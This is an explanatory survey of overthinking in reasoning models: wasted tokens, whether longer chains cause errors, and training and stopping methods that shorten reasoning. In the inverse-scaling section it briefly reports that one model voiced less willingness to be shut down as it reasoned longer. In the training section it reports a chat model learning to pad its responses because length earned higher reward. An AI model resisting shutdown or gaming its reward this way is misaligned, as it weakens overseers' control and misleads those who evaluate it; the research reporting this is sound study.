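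The leading products can now avoid the worst waste on trivial questions by skipping reasoning, but how often they do so is harder to establish. Anthropic's documentation describes the behaviour but doesn't give average token counts for easy and hard requests, and OpenAI gives figures for GPT-5.1 only relative to GPT-5.

### Software agents that plan instead of acting

Overthinking has a different meaning in research on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) define it as relying on internal reasoning instead of getting information from the environment. They tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software bugs.

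They looked for three kinds of behaviour:

- **Analysis paralysis.** The agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions.** After an error, it issues several dependent commands at once without waiting for the results.
- **Premature disengagement.** It stops because it expects its solution to work, or to fail, without testing it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10 for these behaviours, without being told whether the agent had fixed the fault. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 runs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and ordinary models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer faults. This doesn't show that too much reasoning caused the failures, because an agent that gives up early or ignores error messages is likely to fail however much it has written.

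OpenAI's o1 had a higher overthinking score at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43). The paper's text gives the difference as 35%, but these averages differ by 14%, and scores varied widely between runs. The model also fixed more of the faults at high effort, 29.1% compared with 21.0%. More reasoning tokens therefore went with slightly less overthinking by this measure, so judging overthinking by token count would give the opposite result. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so its scores reflect only its visible behaviour.

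A possible explanation is that higher effort makes o1 act more as well as reason more. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Claude also reads more files, runs more tests and double-checks more of its work at higher effort. The way an agent issues commands also affects the results. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 use its built-in format for calling tools, its overthinking score at high effort fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and it fixed 47.7% of the faults.

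### From token counts to waste

Repeated checks that look like overthinking can still improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on date questions of medium difficulty by stopping Qwen3-32B once it had confirmed an answer twice in a row. This cut the average length from about 4,000 words to 1,874 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 69%. Allowing a third confirmation raised accuracy to 80%. For Qwen3-235B, stopping after two confirmations raised accuracy from 53% to 62%, so the value of checking depends on the model.

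Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the value of a correct answer. At the invented prices used earlier, a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a thousand tokens cost 2.5 cents. A 500-token check therefore costs 1.25 cents and is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 12.5 percentage points. If a correct answer were worth $10, an improvement of 0.125 percentage points would be enough.

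The measured waste depends on the baseline. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens on an easy question and first states the correct answer after 400. With reasoning off, it answers correctly in 100 tokens, and the shortest correct answer from any model is 50 tokens long. For simplicity, the table ignores the final answer that follows the reasoning.

| Source | Baseline | Excess tokens |
|---|---|---|
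| Chen and colleagues | First correct answer in the response | 600 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same model with reasoning off | 900 |
| Pu and colleagues | Shortest correct answer from any model | 950 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | No reasoning tokens | 1,000 |

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) criticises earlier work, including that of Chen and colleagues, for using a model's own behaviour to decide what counts as redundant. Outcome efficiency counts all the tokens before the first correct answer as useful, though hundreds of them may be unnecessary. A baseline from other models avoids this problem, but the tested model may be unable to match it.

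Some of these measures don't work for models that hide their reasoning. Anthropic reports the total number of reasoning tokens Claude used but returns only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so outsiders can't see where the first correct answer appeared or how often the model repeated it. Comparisons with reasoning turned off can also be misleading. According to Docker's documentation for its agent software, older OpenAI reasoning models produce hidden reasoning tokens even when the software's reasoning setting is "none". *OptimalThinkingBench* counts no reasoning tokens for non-reasoning models, although they may work through a problem in their visible answers.

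Token counts are also a poor guide to cost when comparing different models, because companies charge different prices per token and models divide the same text into tokens differently. In Yang and colleagues' tests on mathematics, a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 cost less than the best combination of calls to cheaper models. Token counts are a better guide for a single model. Running o1 on the software benchmark cost about $1,400 at high effort and $400 at low effort.

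## Whether extra reasoning causes wrong answers

Even among answers to the same question, a long chain of reasoning may result from a mistake rather than cause it. To test this, researchers have cut chains short or made models continue, but these experiments can also exaggerate the harm from extra reasoning.

### Several answers to the same question

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers to each question from four open reasoning models. For each question, they compared the shortest reasoning chain, the longest and a random one, excluding chains that hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

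| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest chains were right far less often than random ones for every model. The shortest chains beat random ones, but by a smaller margin. With GPQA-Diamond included, the shortest chains did worse than random ones in four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a result by 3.3 percentage points.

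Su and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each of two small models. They ranked the answers to each question by length and calculated accuracy at each rank. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose with length, peaked at the second or fourth shortest answer, and then fell. In the other combination, the shortest answers were the most accurate. Part of the decline may come from their cap on length, which cuts off the longest answers.

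### A stuck model writes more

Some of a model's attempts at a question may start better than others. Suppose 70% of attempts find a good approach, take about 3,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other 30% get stuck, take about 10,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. Among 20 attempts, the shortest almost certainly comes from the good group and the longest from the stuck group. The shortest attempts are then right 90% of the time, randomly chosen ones 72% and the longest 30%.

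This looks much like the results in the table, but in this example the extra reasoning helps. If the stuck attempts had to answer after 3,000 tokens, perhaps only 10% of them would be right, and overall accuracy would fall from 72% to 66%.

Choosing short chains can therefore be a good policy even if length does no harm. Hassid and colleagues propose starting several chains in parallel, stopping the rest once the first few finish, and taking a vote among the finished ones. Voting among the first three to finish beat a majority vote over all the chains at every compute budget and was up to 33% faster. Taking only the first finished chain worked well on small budgets, but on larger budgets it fell behind the majority vote for three of the four models.

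Word counts fit the idea that models are often stuck when they produce long chains. On the competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers contained an average of 323 words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", while its right answers contained 188. For the other three models, right answers contained fewer of these words than wrong answers, even when the chains were of similar length.

Hassid and colleagues also divided the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. Models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third as on the easiest. On the hardest third of the competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's right answers averaged 23,000 tokens and its wrong ones 31,700. But on the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, all four models' right answers were as long as their wrong ones or slightly longer. So greater length is not always even correlated with error.

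### Dropping ideas too soon

A long wrong answer can also be a case of underthinking, if the model abandoned a promising idea. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied this in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model to split each response into "thoughts" wherever the approach changed, often at a word such as "alternatively". On AIME 2024, wrong answers had on average 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between thoughts. For two non-reasoning models, wrong and right answers were about the same length.

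In one example, QwQ went through 25 thoughts in 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess. Its first thought, which took 411 tokens, could have led to the answer. Wang and colleagues define an underthinking score as the share of a wrong response that comes after the first correct thought, here 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%. Over N wrong responses, the average is

ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the length of response i and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response with no correct thought scores zero. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37% on AIME 2024, 59% on GPQA-Diamond and 65% on the hardest level of MATH-500.

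The score depends on deciding which thoughts were correct. Two judge models assessed each thought alongside the correct answer, and a thought counted as correct if at least one judge expressed full confidence that it led to that answer. Over 70% of wrong responses contained a thought that counted as correct. However, in a test on 90 thoughts, the judges accepted about 18% of the wrong ones. If such errors are independent, a response with six wrong thoughts has about a 70% chance of containing at least one that the judges accept. Judging errors could therefore account for most of the wrong responses that appeared to contain a correct thought.

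The comparison of right and wrong answers also pools different questions, so harder questions may explain both the switching and the errors. An intervention gives better evidence. Without retraining QwQ, Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that signal a switch as it wrote, and they report higher accuracy on all their test sets. On AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% depending on how much they lowered the probability and for how long.

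If switching does cause errors, the remedy is to make the model persist with an idea, whereas for harmful overthinking it is to make the model stop. The length of a wrong answer isn't enough to tell which remedy would help.

### Making a model continue

Researchers can avoid the problem of stuck attempts by setting the length of the reasoning themselves. In a method called budget forcing, they add the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise finish early, and make it answer once it reaches a token limit. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used this method with 32 limits between 500 and 16,000 tokens. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

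| Token limit | R1-Distill 32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The marginal gain from extra tokens shrinks steadily. For the R1 model, each additional 500 tokens added about 3.2 percentage points up to 2,000 tokens, but 0.9 between 4,000 and 8,000. The evidence for a decline after 12,000 tokens is much weaker. The drop is 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points, although a single problem is worth 1.7 points.

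On MATH-500, accuracy peaked later on harder problems, at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and about 7,500 for the hardest. Every problem was tested at every token limit, so this pattern can't be the result of stuck attempts running longer. On easy problems, though, accuracy is close to its ceiling even at low limits, so a few answers can determine where the peak falls.

Zhou and colleagues also count how often answers flip from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, between one token limit and the next. They report more harmful flips than helpful ones from 7,000 tokens onwards. They put the crossover at 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for the hardest.

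The flip counts can't be right as described. From 8,000 tokens onwards, the paper lists 43 helpful and 61 harmful flips for the R1 model on AIME, which would leave it with 18 fewer correct answers at 16,000 tokens, but its accuracy rose by 1.1 points over that range. From 1,000 tokens onwards, the flips add up to a net gain of 111 correct answers on a set of only 60 problems. The accuracy figures are therefore a better guide than the flip counts.

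Budget forcing may also cause some of the harm it is used to measure. In 54 of 80 harmful flips that Zhou and colleagues read, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. In one, it had correctly counted 220 possibilities at 4,000 tokens, then double-checked and changed the count to 198. An inserted "Wait" encourages this kind of doubt. Zhou and colleagues also checked 312 chains that ran past 8,000 tokens without forcing, and found that accuracy still fell with length. But those chains came from different questions, most of them hard, so this check can't separate the effect of length from that of question difficulty, which was the purpose of forcing.

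### More varied answers

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, also found that accuracy rises and then falls when they prolong reasoning with words such as "Wait". They argue that extra reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, which at first brings more of them near the correct one but later spreads them too widely.

Suppose an answer counts as correct if it lies within half a unit of the true value, and a model's answers follow a bell curve centred two units away. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only 0.1% of answers are correct. The share rises to 6% at a standard deviation of 1 and 12% at 2, then falls to 9% at 4 and 5% at 8. The model's typical answer is equally wrong in every case, so the model hasn't become better at the problem. If the curve is centred on the true value, a wider spread only lowers accuracy, from 68% at a standard deviation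 of 0.5 to 38% at 1. If extra reasoning widens the spread, this could explain why forced reasoning starts to hurt earlier on easy questions.

Growing variety in a model's answers can't explain most of what reasoning achieves, however. If a model's typical answer is wrong, more variety alone can't make the model right more than half the time. Yet Qwen3-32B solved most of He and colleagues' four-rotation problems with its chain of thought and almost none without it. Growing variety more plausibly explains what happens when someone prolongs a chain that the model would otherwise have ended.

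Ghosal and colleagues recommend dividing the same number of tokens among several independent reasoning chains and taking a vote on their answers, which did better in their tests than extending one chain.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason longer. There are four families:

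- **Counting with distractors.** A simple counting question comes with irrelevant details.
- **Regression with misleading features.** The model predicts a number from data in which some features look informative but aren't.
- **Deduction.** The model has to keep track of many constraints, as in a logic puzzle.
- **AI risk.** The questions ask, for example, whether the model is willing to be turned off.

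Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned longer on one counting question whose answer is 2. Their reasoning often started with the question's irrelevant details, moved to the simple answer, and then returned to the details. On the AI risk questions, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. Those questions have no correct answer, so the drop is a change in behaviour rather than a loss of accuracy.

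The study's researchers ask for a certain amount of reasoning, such as 4,096 tokens, but compare accuracy with the number of tokens the model actually wrote. One objection is that, under the same request, a confused model may write more and also be wrong more often. Controlling for the difficulty of the question doesn't remove this effect, because the model may be confused in only some of its attempts. But confusion wouldn't explain a drop in accuracy as the requested amount increases, since the researchers choose that amount before the model gets confused.

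The researchers also looked for tasks that would show this decline, so their results don't establish how often longer reasoning does harm on ordinary questions. They are still good evidence that it can, particularly when a question contains tempting but irrelevant material.

### Cutting a chain and forcing an answer

Caldarella and colleagues compare a finished reasoning chain with its own earlier parts by forcing an answer at successive points. To end the reasoning at each point, they add text that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". A bad start affects every later point of the same chain, so it can't by itself explain why an answer was correct at one point and wrong at the end.

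The tests mainly used models that answer questions about images, but text-only models behaved similarly. Stopping each reasoning chain at its first correct answer would raise Qwen3's accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7% on AIME 2025 and from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA. These gains equal the rate of harmful overthinking by definition, so they aren't separate evidence of harm. The rule keeps every chain that ends with a correct answer and adds the chains that reached a correct answer but didn't end with one.

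Caldarella and colleagues also followed the image models' chains after the first correct answer. About 100 steps later, only around 20% of the chains still gave the correct answer. But most chains end sooner, and those that go on for another 100 steps are probably ones where the model was stuck or unsure. The researchers had another model classify the mistakes in the 4,842 chains that reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one. It classified most of them as misread images or faulty logic, and calculation errors were not the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark.

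*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* uses a more careful version of the method, called step-wise truncation probing. The study covers 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Six models wrote 16 reasoning chains for each question, and the researchers cut every chain about every 256 tokens. They sampled 16 answers at each cut to estimate accuracy at that point, instead of relying on a single answer.

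They then find the earliest point at which a chain's accuracy is highest and calculate two measures:

- **Overthinking ratio:** the share of the chain's reasoning tokens that come after this point.
- **Accuracy degradation:** the accuracy at this point minus the accuracy at the end of the chain.

Suppose a chain has 5,000 tokens, and 14 of the 16 answers are correct after 2,000 tokens but only 12 at the end. The overthinking ratio is 60%, because 3,000 of the 5,000 tokens come after the 2,000-token mark. The accuracy degradation is 12.5 percentage points, because accuracy falls from 87.5% to 75%. Across all models and benchmarks, the ratio averaged 64.3% and the degradation averaged 9.0 points.

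The ratio includes reasoning that never produced a correct answer. Accuracy in such a chain stays at zero, so it is at its maximum from the start, and the measure counts the whole chain as overthinking. Those tokens were wasted, but the model didn't reason past a correct answer.

### The best stopping point in hindsight

Both studies pick the best stopping point after seeing the results, which makes the loss in accuracy from further reasoning look larger than it is. Suppose a chain's accuracy is 50% at every point, so further reasoning neither helps nor harms. If researchers sample 8 answers independently at each of 20 points, some points will score well above 50% by luck, and the expected best score is about 82%. Accuracy then appears to fall by 32 percentage points between the best point and the end of the chain. With 16 answers per point, the expected best score is 73%, and the apparent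 loss is still 23 points.

An average GPQA chain in the step-wise study has about 22 cuts with 16 answers at each, so the second example resembles the real experiment. Most real chains should show less bias than the example, because luck matters less when nearly all of a chain's answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* repeats the calculation with only some of the answers at each cut, which allows a rough correction. The average degradation is 11.07 points with 4 answers, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. These figures lie almost exactly on the curve 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut, which suggests a degradation of about 7 points with unlimited answers.

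Even 7 points would overstate the harm done by continuing to reason. For example, a chain might waver between two candidate answers, so that its accuracy alternates between 90% and 10%, and be equally likely to end in either state. Its accuracy is always 90% at its best point but averages 50% at the end. This looks like a loss of 40 points, yet no fixed stopping point would do better than another.

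The loss is smaller when the stopping rule has less freedom. Full chains are right 72.3% of the time. The study calculates the best accuracy that three kinds of stopping rule could reach if chosen with knowledge of the results. Accuracy is about 81% if each chain can have its own stopping point, about 76% if all 16 chains for a question must share one token limit, and about 73% if the only choice for each question is between full reasoning and none.

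The study also compares accuracy at neighbouring cuts, without selecting the best one. Late in the chains, most steps from one cut to the next left accuracy unchanged, but in some ranges of length, more steps lowered it than raised it. This is better evidence that extra reasoning does harm, though it applies only to chains long enough to reach those ranges.

Caldarella and colleagues' result is more exposed to the bias, because a single correct answer anywhere in the chain is enough. They report a loss of 33.3 points for Qwen3 on AIME 2025, while the step-wise study found an average loss of 4.9 points on three years of AIME problems. The two studies tested different models, but they also treat lucky answers differently. If 2 of 16 answers are correct at one point in a chain and none are correct elsewhere, the step-wise study records a loss of 12.5 points. Caldarella and colleagues take only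 one answer at that point, and if it happens to be correct, they count the whole chain as harmful overthinking.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the bias because they choose one token limit for all 60 problems rather than a separate one for each chain. Their estimate of the loss is also the smallest.

### Saving tokens and gaining accuracy

Much of a reasoning chain can be unnecessary without greatly reducing accuracy. In the step-wise study, the overthinking ratio was higher on MATH-500 than on GPQA-Diamond, but the loss of accuracy was only 1.8 points on MATH-500, compared with 17.0 points on GPQA-Diamond. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between the two measures was slightly negative (−0.33). The large loss on GPQA-Diamond may partly reflect guessing, because the test is multiple-choice and the models got 37% right with no reasoning.

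*Stop When Reasoning Converges* finds that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the model's final answer first appears. This figure measures only waste. It counts right and wrong final answers alike, so it can't show whether the later tokens did harm. It also doesn't mean that a model could save half its tokens, because when an answer first appears, nobody knows yet that it will be the final one.

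The simplest stopping rule that works without the correct answer stops when consecutive trial answers agree. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested this rule on three models. It saved 82% to 91% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 58.0% to 35.1% on the weakest model and from 81.7% to 23.2% on the strongest. A model can evidently repeat a wrong answer several times before it finds the right one.

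Caldarella and colleagues tried a similar rule on their image models. Stopping after five unchanged answers roughly halved the length of the chains and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The smaller loss is unsurprising, since some of these questions hardly need reasoning. On AI2D, a diagram question set, reasoning raised the models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The researchers also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% under this rule, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They found that 76.6% of the full chains reach a correct answer at some point, and cutting chains can't increase that share. Since 64.3% of the shortened chains end correctly, at most 12.3% could have reached a correct answer and lost it.

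*Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes a more cautious rule. It waits until a step of the reasoning mostly repeats the one before, then checks that the trial answer is confident and stable. A fallback also stops long chains that keep repeating. Across five models and five benchmarks, the rule reduced token use by 26.2%, counting the tokens used for trial answers, with about the same accuracy.

For the three models the paper reports in most detail, average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points. But the average weights each 30-problem AIME competition the same as much larger benchmarks. For the model with the largest gain, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the whole improvement amounts to four AIME problems. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the two largest benchmarks, accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

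The fallback also gives some direct evidence about stuck chains. In 53% to 68% of the cases where it stopped a chain, the answer was wrong both with the early stop and with the full chain, so stopping these long chains didn't correct the answer.

The table compares the gain over full chains in these studies. They used different models and questions, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Stopping point | Source | Gain in accuracy (points) |
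|---|---|---|
| First correct answer in each chain | Caldarella and colleagues, Qwen3 on AIME 2025 | 33.3 |
| Best point in each chain | Step-wise truncation, average | 9.0 |
| Best token limit for each question | Step-wise truncation, average | About 4 |
| Best token limit for all questions | Zhou and colleagues, R1-Distill on AIME | 0.9 |
| A rule that doesn't know the answer | *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, three models | 0.4 to 2.2 |

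The potential savings in tokens are much larger. In the step-wise study, stopping points chosen in hindsight could match the accuracy of full chains with 14% of the tokens if each chain was stopped separately, or with 35% if one limit was set per question. Rules that work without hindsight save far less, and some save nothing because they require trial answers too often. With one such rule, an 8B Nemotron model used about four times as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond as its full chains did.

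## How training sets reasoning length

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens therefore gets the same reward as one after 400. If a model is right 78% of the time with 800 tokens and 80% with 1,600, this training favours 1,600. Wu and colleagues' theorem covers the simplest case, in which training settles on the most accurate length.

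On a trivial question, the reward may not influence reasoning length. Common training methods compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above average. If all the answers are correct, none scores above average, so the question has no effect on the model and training does not discourage redundant work, such as producing thirteen solutions to 2 + 3.

### How GRPO spreads rewards over tokens

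The best known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. It samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original version averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in an answer of Lᵢ tokens has a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ.

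Suppose four of eight answers are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The penalty per token is 0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens. Among correct answers, the short ones get the larger boost per token, so the formula favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

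*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and argued that it may explain part of the steady growth in response length that DeepSeek saw when it trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1. The paper also found the bias in several open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method.

The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by length, so every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), these changes make training updates noisier. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains another correction, DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

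### When training lengthens chains and when it shortens them

The best evidence that wrong answers drive the growth in length comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained a model with and without the division by the standard deviation, and responses grew faster and stayed longer with the division. It then trained one model only on positive advantages and another only on negative ones. The negative-only model showed the same growth in length, while the positive-only model behaved like the one trained without the division. Rewards rose at the same pace in every run over the first 25 training steps, so the extra length didn't speed up learning.

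*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a similar contrast with a simpler training method. Training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

The size of the effect in ordinary GRPO is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is modest, because correct and wrong answers usually have about equal influence on each update. Since the bias favors short correct answers and long wrong ones, it pushes toward shorter responses when most answers are correct and longer responses when most are wrong. In GSPO, a variant of GRPO, correct answers come to dominate the updates, and responses tend to shrink.

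Responses can lengthen much more when the reward doesn't depend on checkable answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to give better chat responses, and their average length on one benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The model had learned to write unnecessarily long responses because they earned higher rewards. When the researchers rescaled the reward to account for length, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 and the average length barely changed, at 1,178 tokens.

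### Preferring shorter correct answers

Chen and colleagues, who counted the thirteen solutions to 2 + 3, also trained the same model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to write less:

1. The model writes ten answers to each problem in a training set, and the researchers discard the wrong ones.
2. They cut the correct answers after the second solution that reaches the correct result, so one check remains. The shortest of these becomes the preferred example, with 879 tokens on average.
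3. The longest correct answer, uncut, becomes the rejected example, with 2,259 tokens on average.
4. A preference-training method called SimPO makes the preferred example more likely relative to the rejected one.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 96.9% | 96.8% | 742 | 382 | 49% |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 96.0% | 773 | 417 | 46% |
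| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 92.8% | 2,408 | 1,331 | 45% |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 59.1% | 3,228 | 2,086 | 35% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9,481 | 5,155 | 46% |

The paper's text gives the saving on MATH-500 as 48.6%, but that figure matches the token counts for ASDiv. The saving calculated from the MATH-500 token counts is 44.7%.

This method saved nearly the same share of tokens on elementary school problems as on AIME, where accuracy fell by the equivalent of one problem out of 30. When the researchers kept only the first correct solution, without the remaining check, the average on MATH-500 fell further, to 1,016 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 91.0%. Training the model only to imitate its shortest correct answers hardly changed the length.

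### Penalties for length

Another remedy subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. A fixed penalty can hurt performance on hard questions, where correct answers tend to be long. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens, then a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2 and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores −0.1, so training favours the wrong answer.

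Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, instead estimate the most accurate length for each question from the group of sampled answers. They assume that the lengths of all answers follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with μ₂ and σ₂. If σ₁ is larger than σ₂, accuracy is highest at a length of

(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²).

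For example, if all answers average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the estimate is 4,200 tokens. The method penalizes only correct answers that are longer than the estimate, and it keeps the penalty small enough that no correct answer has a negative advantage.

SmartThinker cut length by up to 52.6% while improving accuracy, with relative gains of up to 16.6% on AIME 2025. It is unlikely to over-shorten answers to hard questions, because when only one sampled answer is correct, the formula uses that answer's own length as the target and applies no penalty. But the penalty's weight is proportional to the share of wrong answers, so it is zero when every answer is correct. The method therefore doesn't directly penalize length on the questions where overthinking is most obvious, and any savings there must come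 from training on harder ones.

The target can also be too short if the short correct answers come from attempts that simply started well.

### Choosing between no, short and long reasoning

A model could also learn to set the length of its response before it starts writing. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to begin each response with the word NoThink, Short or Long.

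- **Rewards.** A correct answer in NoThink mode earns 1.3 at zero length, and the reward shrinks with every token. In Short mode it starts at 1.2 and shrinks more slowly. In Long mode it is always 1. NoThink therefore pays best up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that.
- **Limits.** During training, a NoThink answer counts as wrong if it takes more than 1,024 tokens, and a Short answer if it takes more than 3,000. Without these limits, the model could choose Short and then reason at length anyway.
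- **Balance.** The model practises all three modes at the start of training. A small correction then favours modes it has been choosing too rarely, because otherwise it tends to settle on a single mode.

They also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all eight answers are correct and their rewards differ only slightly because of length, the division produces advantages as large as when some answers are wrong.

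| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1,930 | 459 | 76% |
| MATH-500 | 79.6% | 78.2% | 4,743 | 2,810 | 41% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 24.8% | 24.9% | 12,266 | 10,716 | 13% |

Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one matches effort to difficulty. The share of tokens it saves falls steeply as the questions get harder. Within MATH-500, the model mostly used NoThink on the easiest level and Long on the hardest, although it never received the difficulty labels.

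The model lost the most accuracy on easy questions. Kassenaar and colleagues say that it stays within one to two points of the original, but it lost five points on GSM8K, so it now underthinks some grade-school problems. At a hypothetical price of 2.5 cents per thousand tokens, the 1,471 tokens saved are worth 3.7 cents. That saving justifies losing five points of accuracy only if a correct answer is worth less than about 74 cents.

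On AIME, the model did as well as it had before training. A version trained to use Long mode on every question did slightly better, reaching 26.4%. Some of the questions the model answered briefly may have needed more work.

An earlier attempt to train the model to choose between a shorter and a longer reasoning mode failed on Countdown puzzles. The model settled on one mode within 30 to 50 training steps. It can learn to choose only if some questions need the longer mode, and almost no Countdown puzzles did. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and more tokens didn't help with the unsolved puzzles.

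### Learning when to stop

Choosing a mode in advance requires a judgment of difficulty from the question alone. A model that decides as it goes along can also use its reasoning so far. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, train this decision as follows:

1. Qwen3-4B writes 1,000 chains of reasoning on 50 mathematics problems of medium difficulty.
2. At up to 40 points in each chain, the researchers ask for a trial answer.
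3. They label a point "stop" if its trial answer and all later ones agree with the answer at the end of the chain. Every other point gets the label "continue".
4. They train the model to end its reasoning at the "stop" points and carry on at the others, with a penalty for changing its other predictions.

In one chain, the trial answer was correct at 1,235 tokens, then became wrong, and was correct again from 1,573 tokens onward, which is where Settle's "stop" labels begin. Once trained, the model doesn't need trial answers.

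In the tests in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, stopping as soon as a few consecutive trial answers agreed greatly reduced accuracy. Settle's labels avoid this problem by taking account of the whole chain, so a wrong answer that the model later corrects is labelled "continue". Because the labels don't depend on the right answer, the model also learns to stop when a chain would repeat a wrong answer to the end, which saves tokens on questions it would get wrong anyway.

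| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 94.5% | 2,053 | 1,167 | 43% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 94.7% | 4,829 | 2,904 | 40% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 93.4% | 90.8% | 7,617 | 4,903 | 36% |
| OlympiadBench | 66.6% | 70.4% | 9,024 | 5,750 | 36% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 55.9% | 8,565 | 7,433 | 13% |
| Minerva (science) | 48.2% | 44.5% | 6,536 | 3,327 | 49% |

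Settle saves 36% to 49% on every benchmark except GPQA-Diamond, so it looks closer to shortening everything than the three-mode model does. But when it stops depends on more than the number of tokens. Among partial chains of the same length whose current answer was correct, the trained model's tendency to stop helped predict which answers would stay correct, while the original model's tendency predicted this no better than chance.

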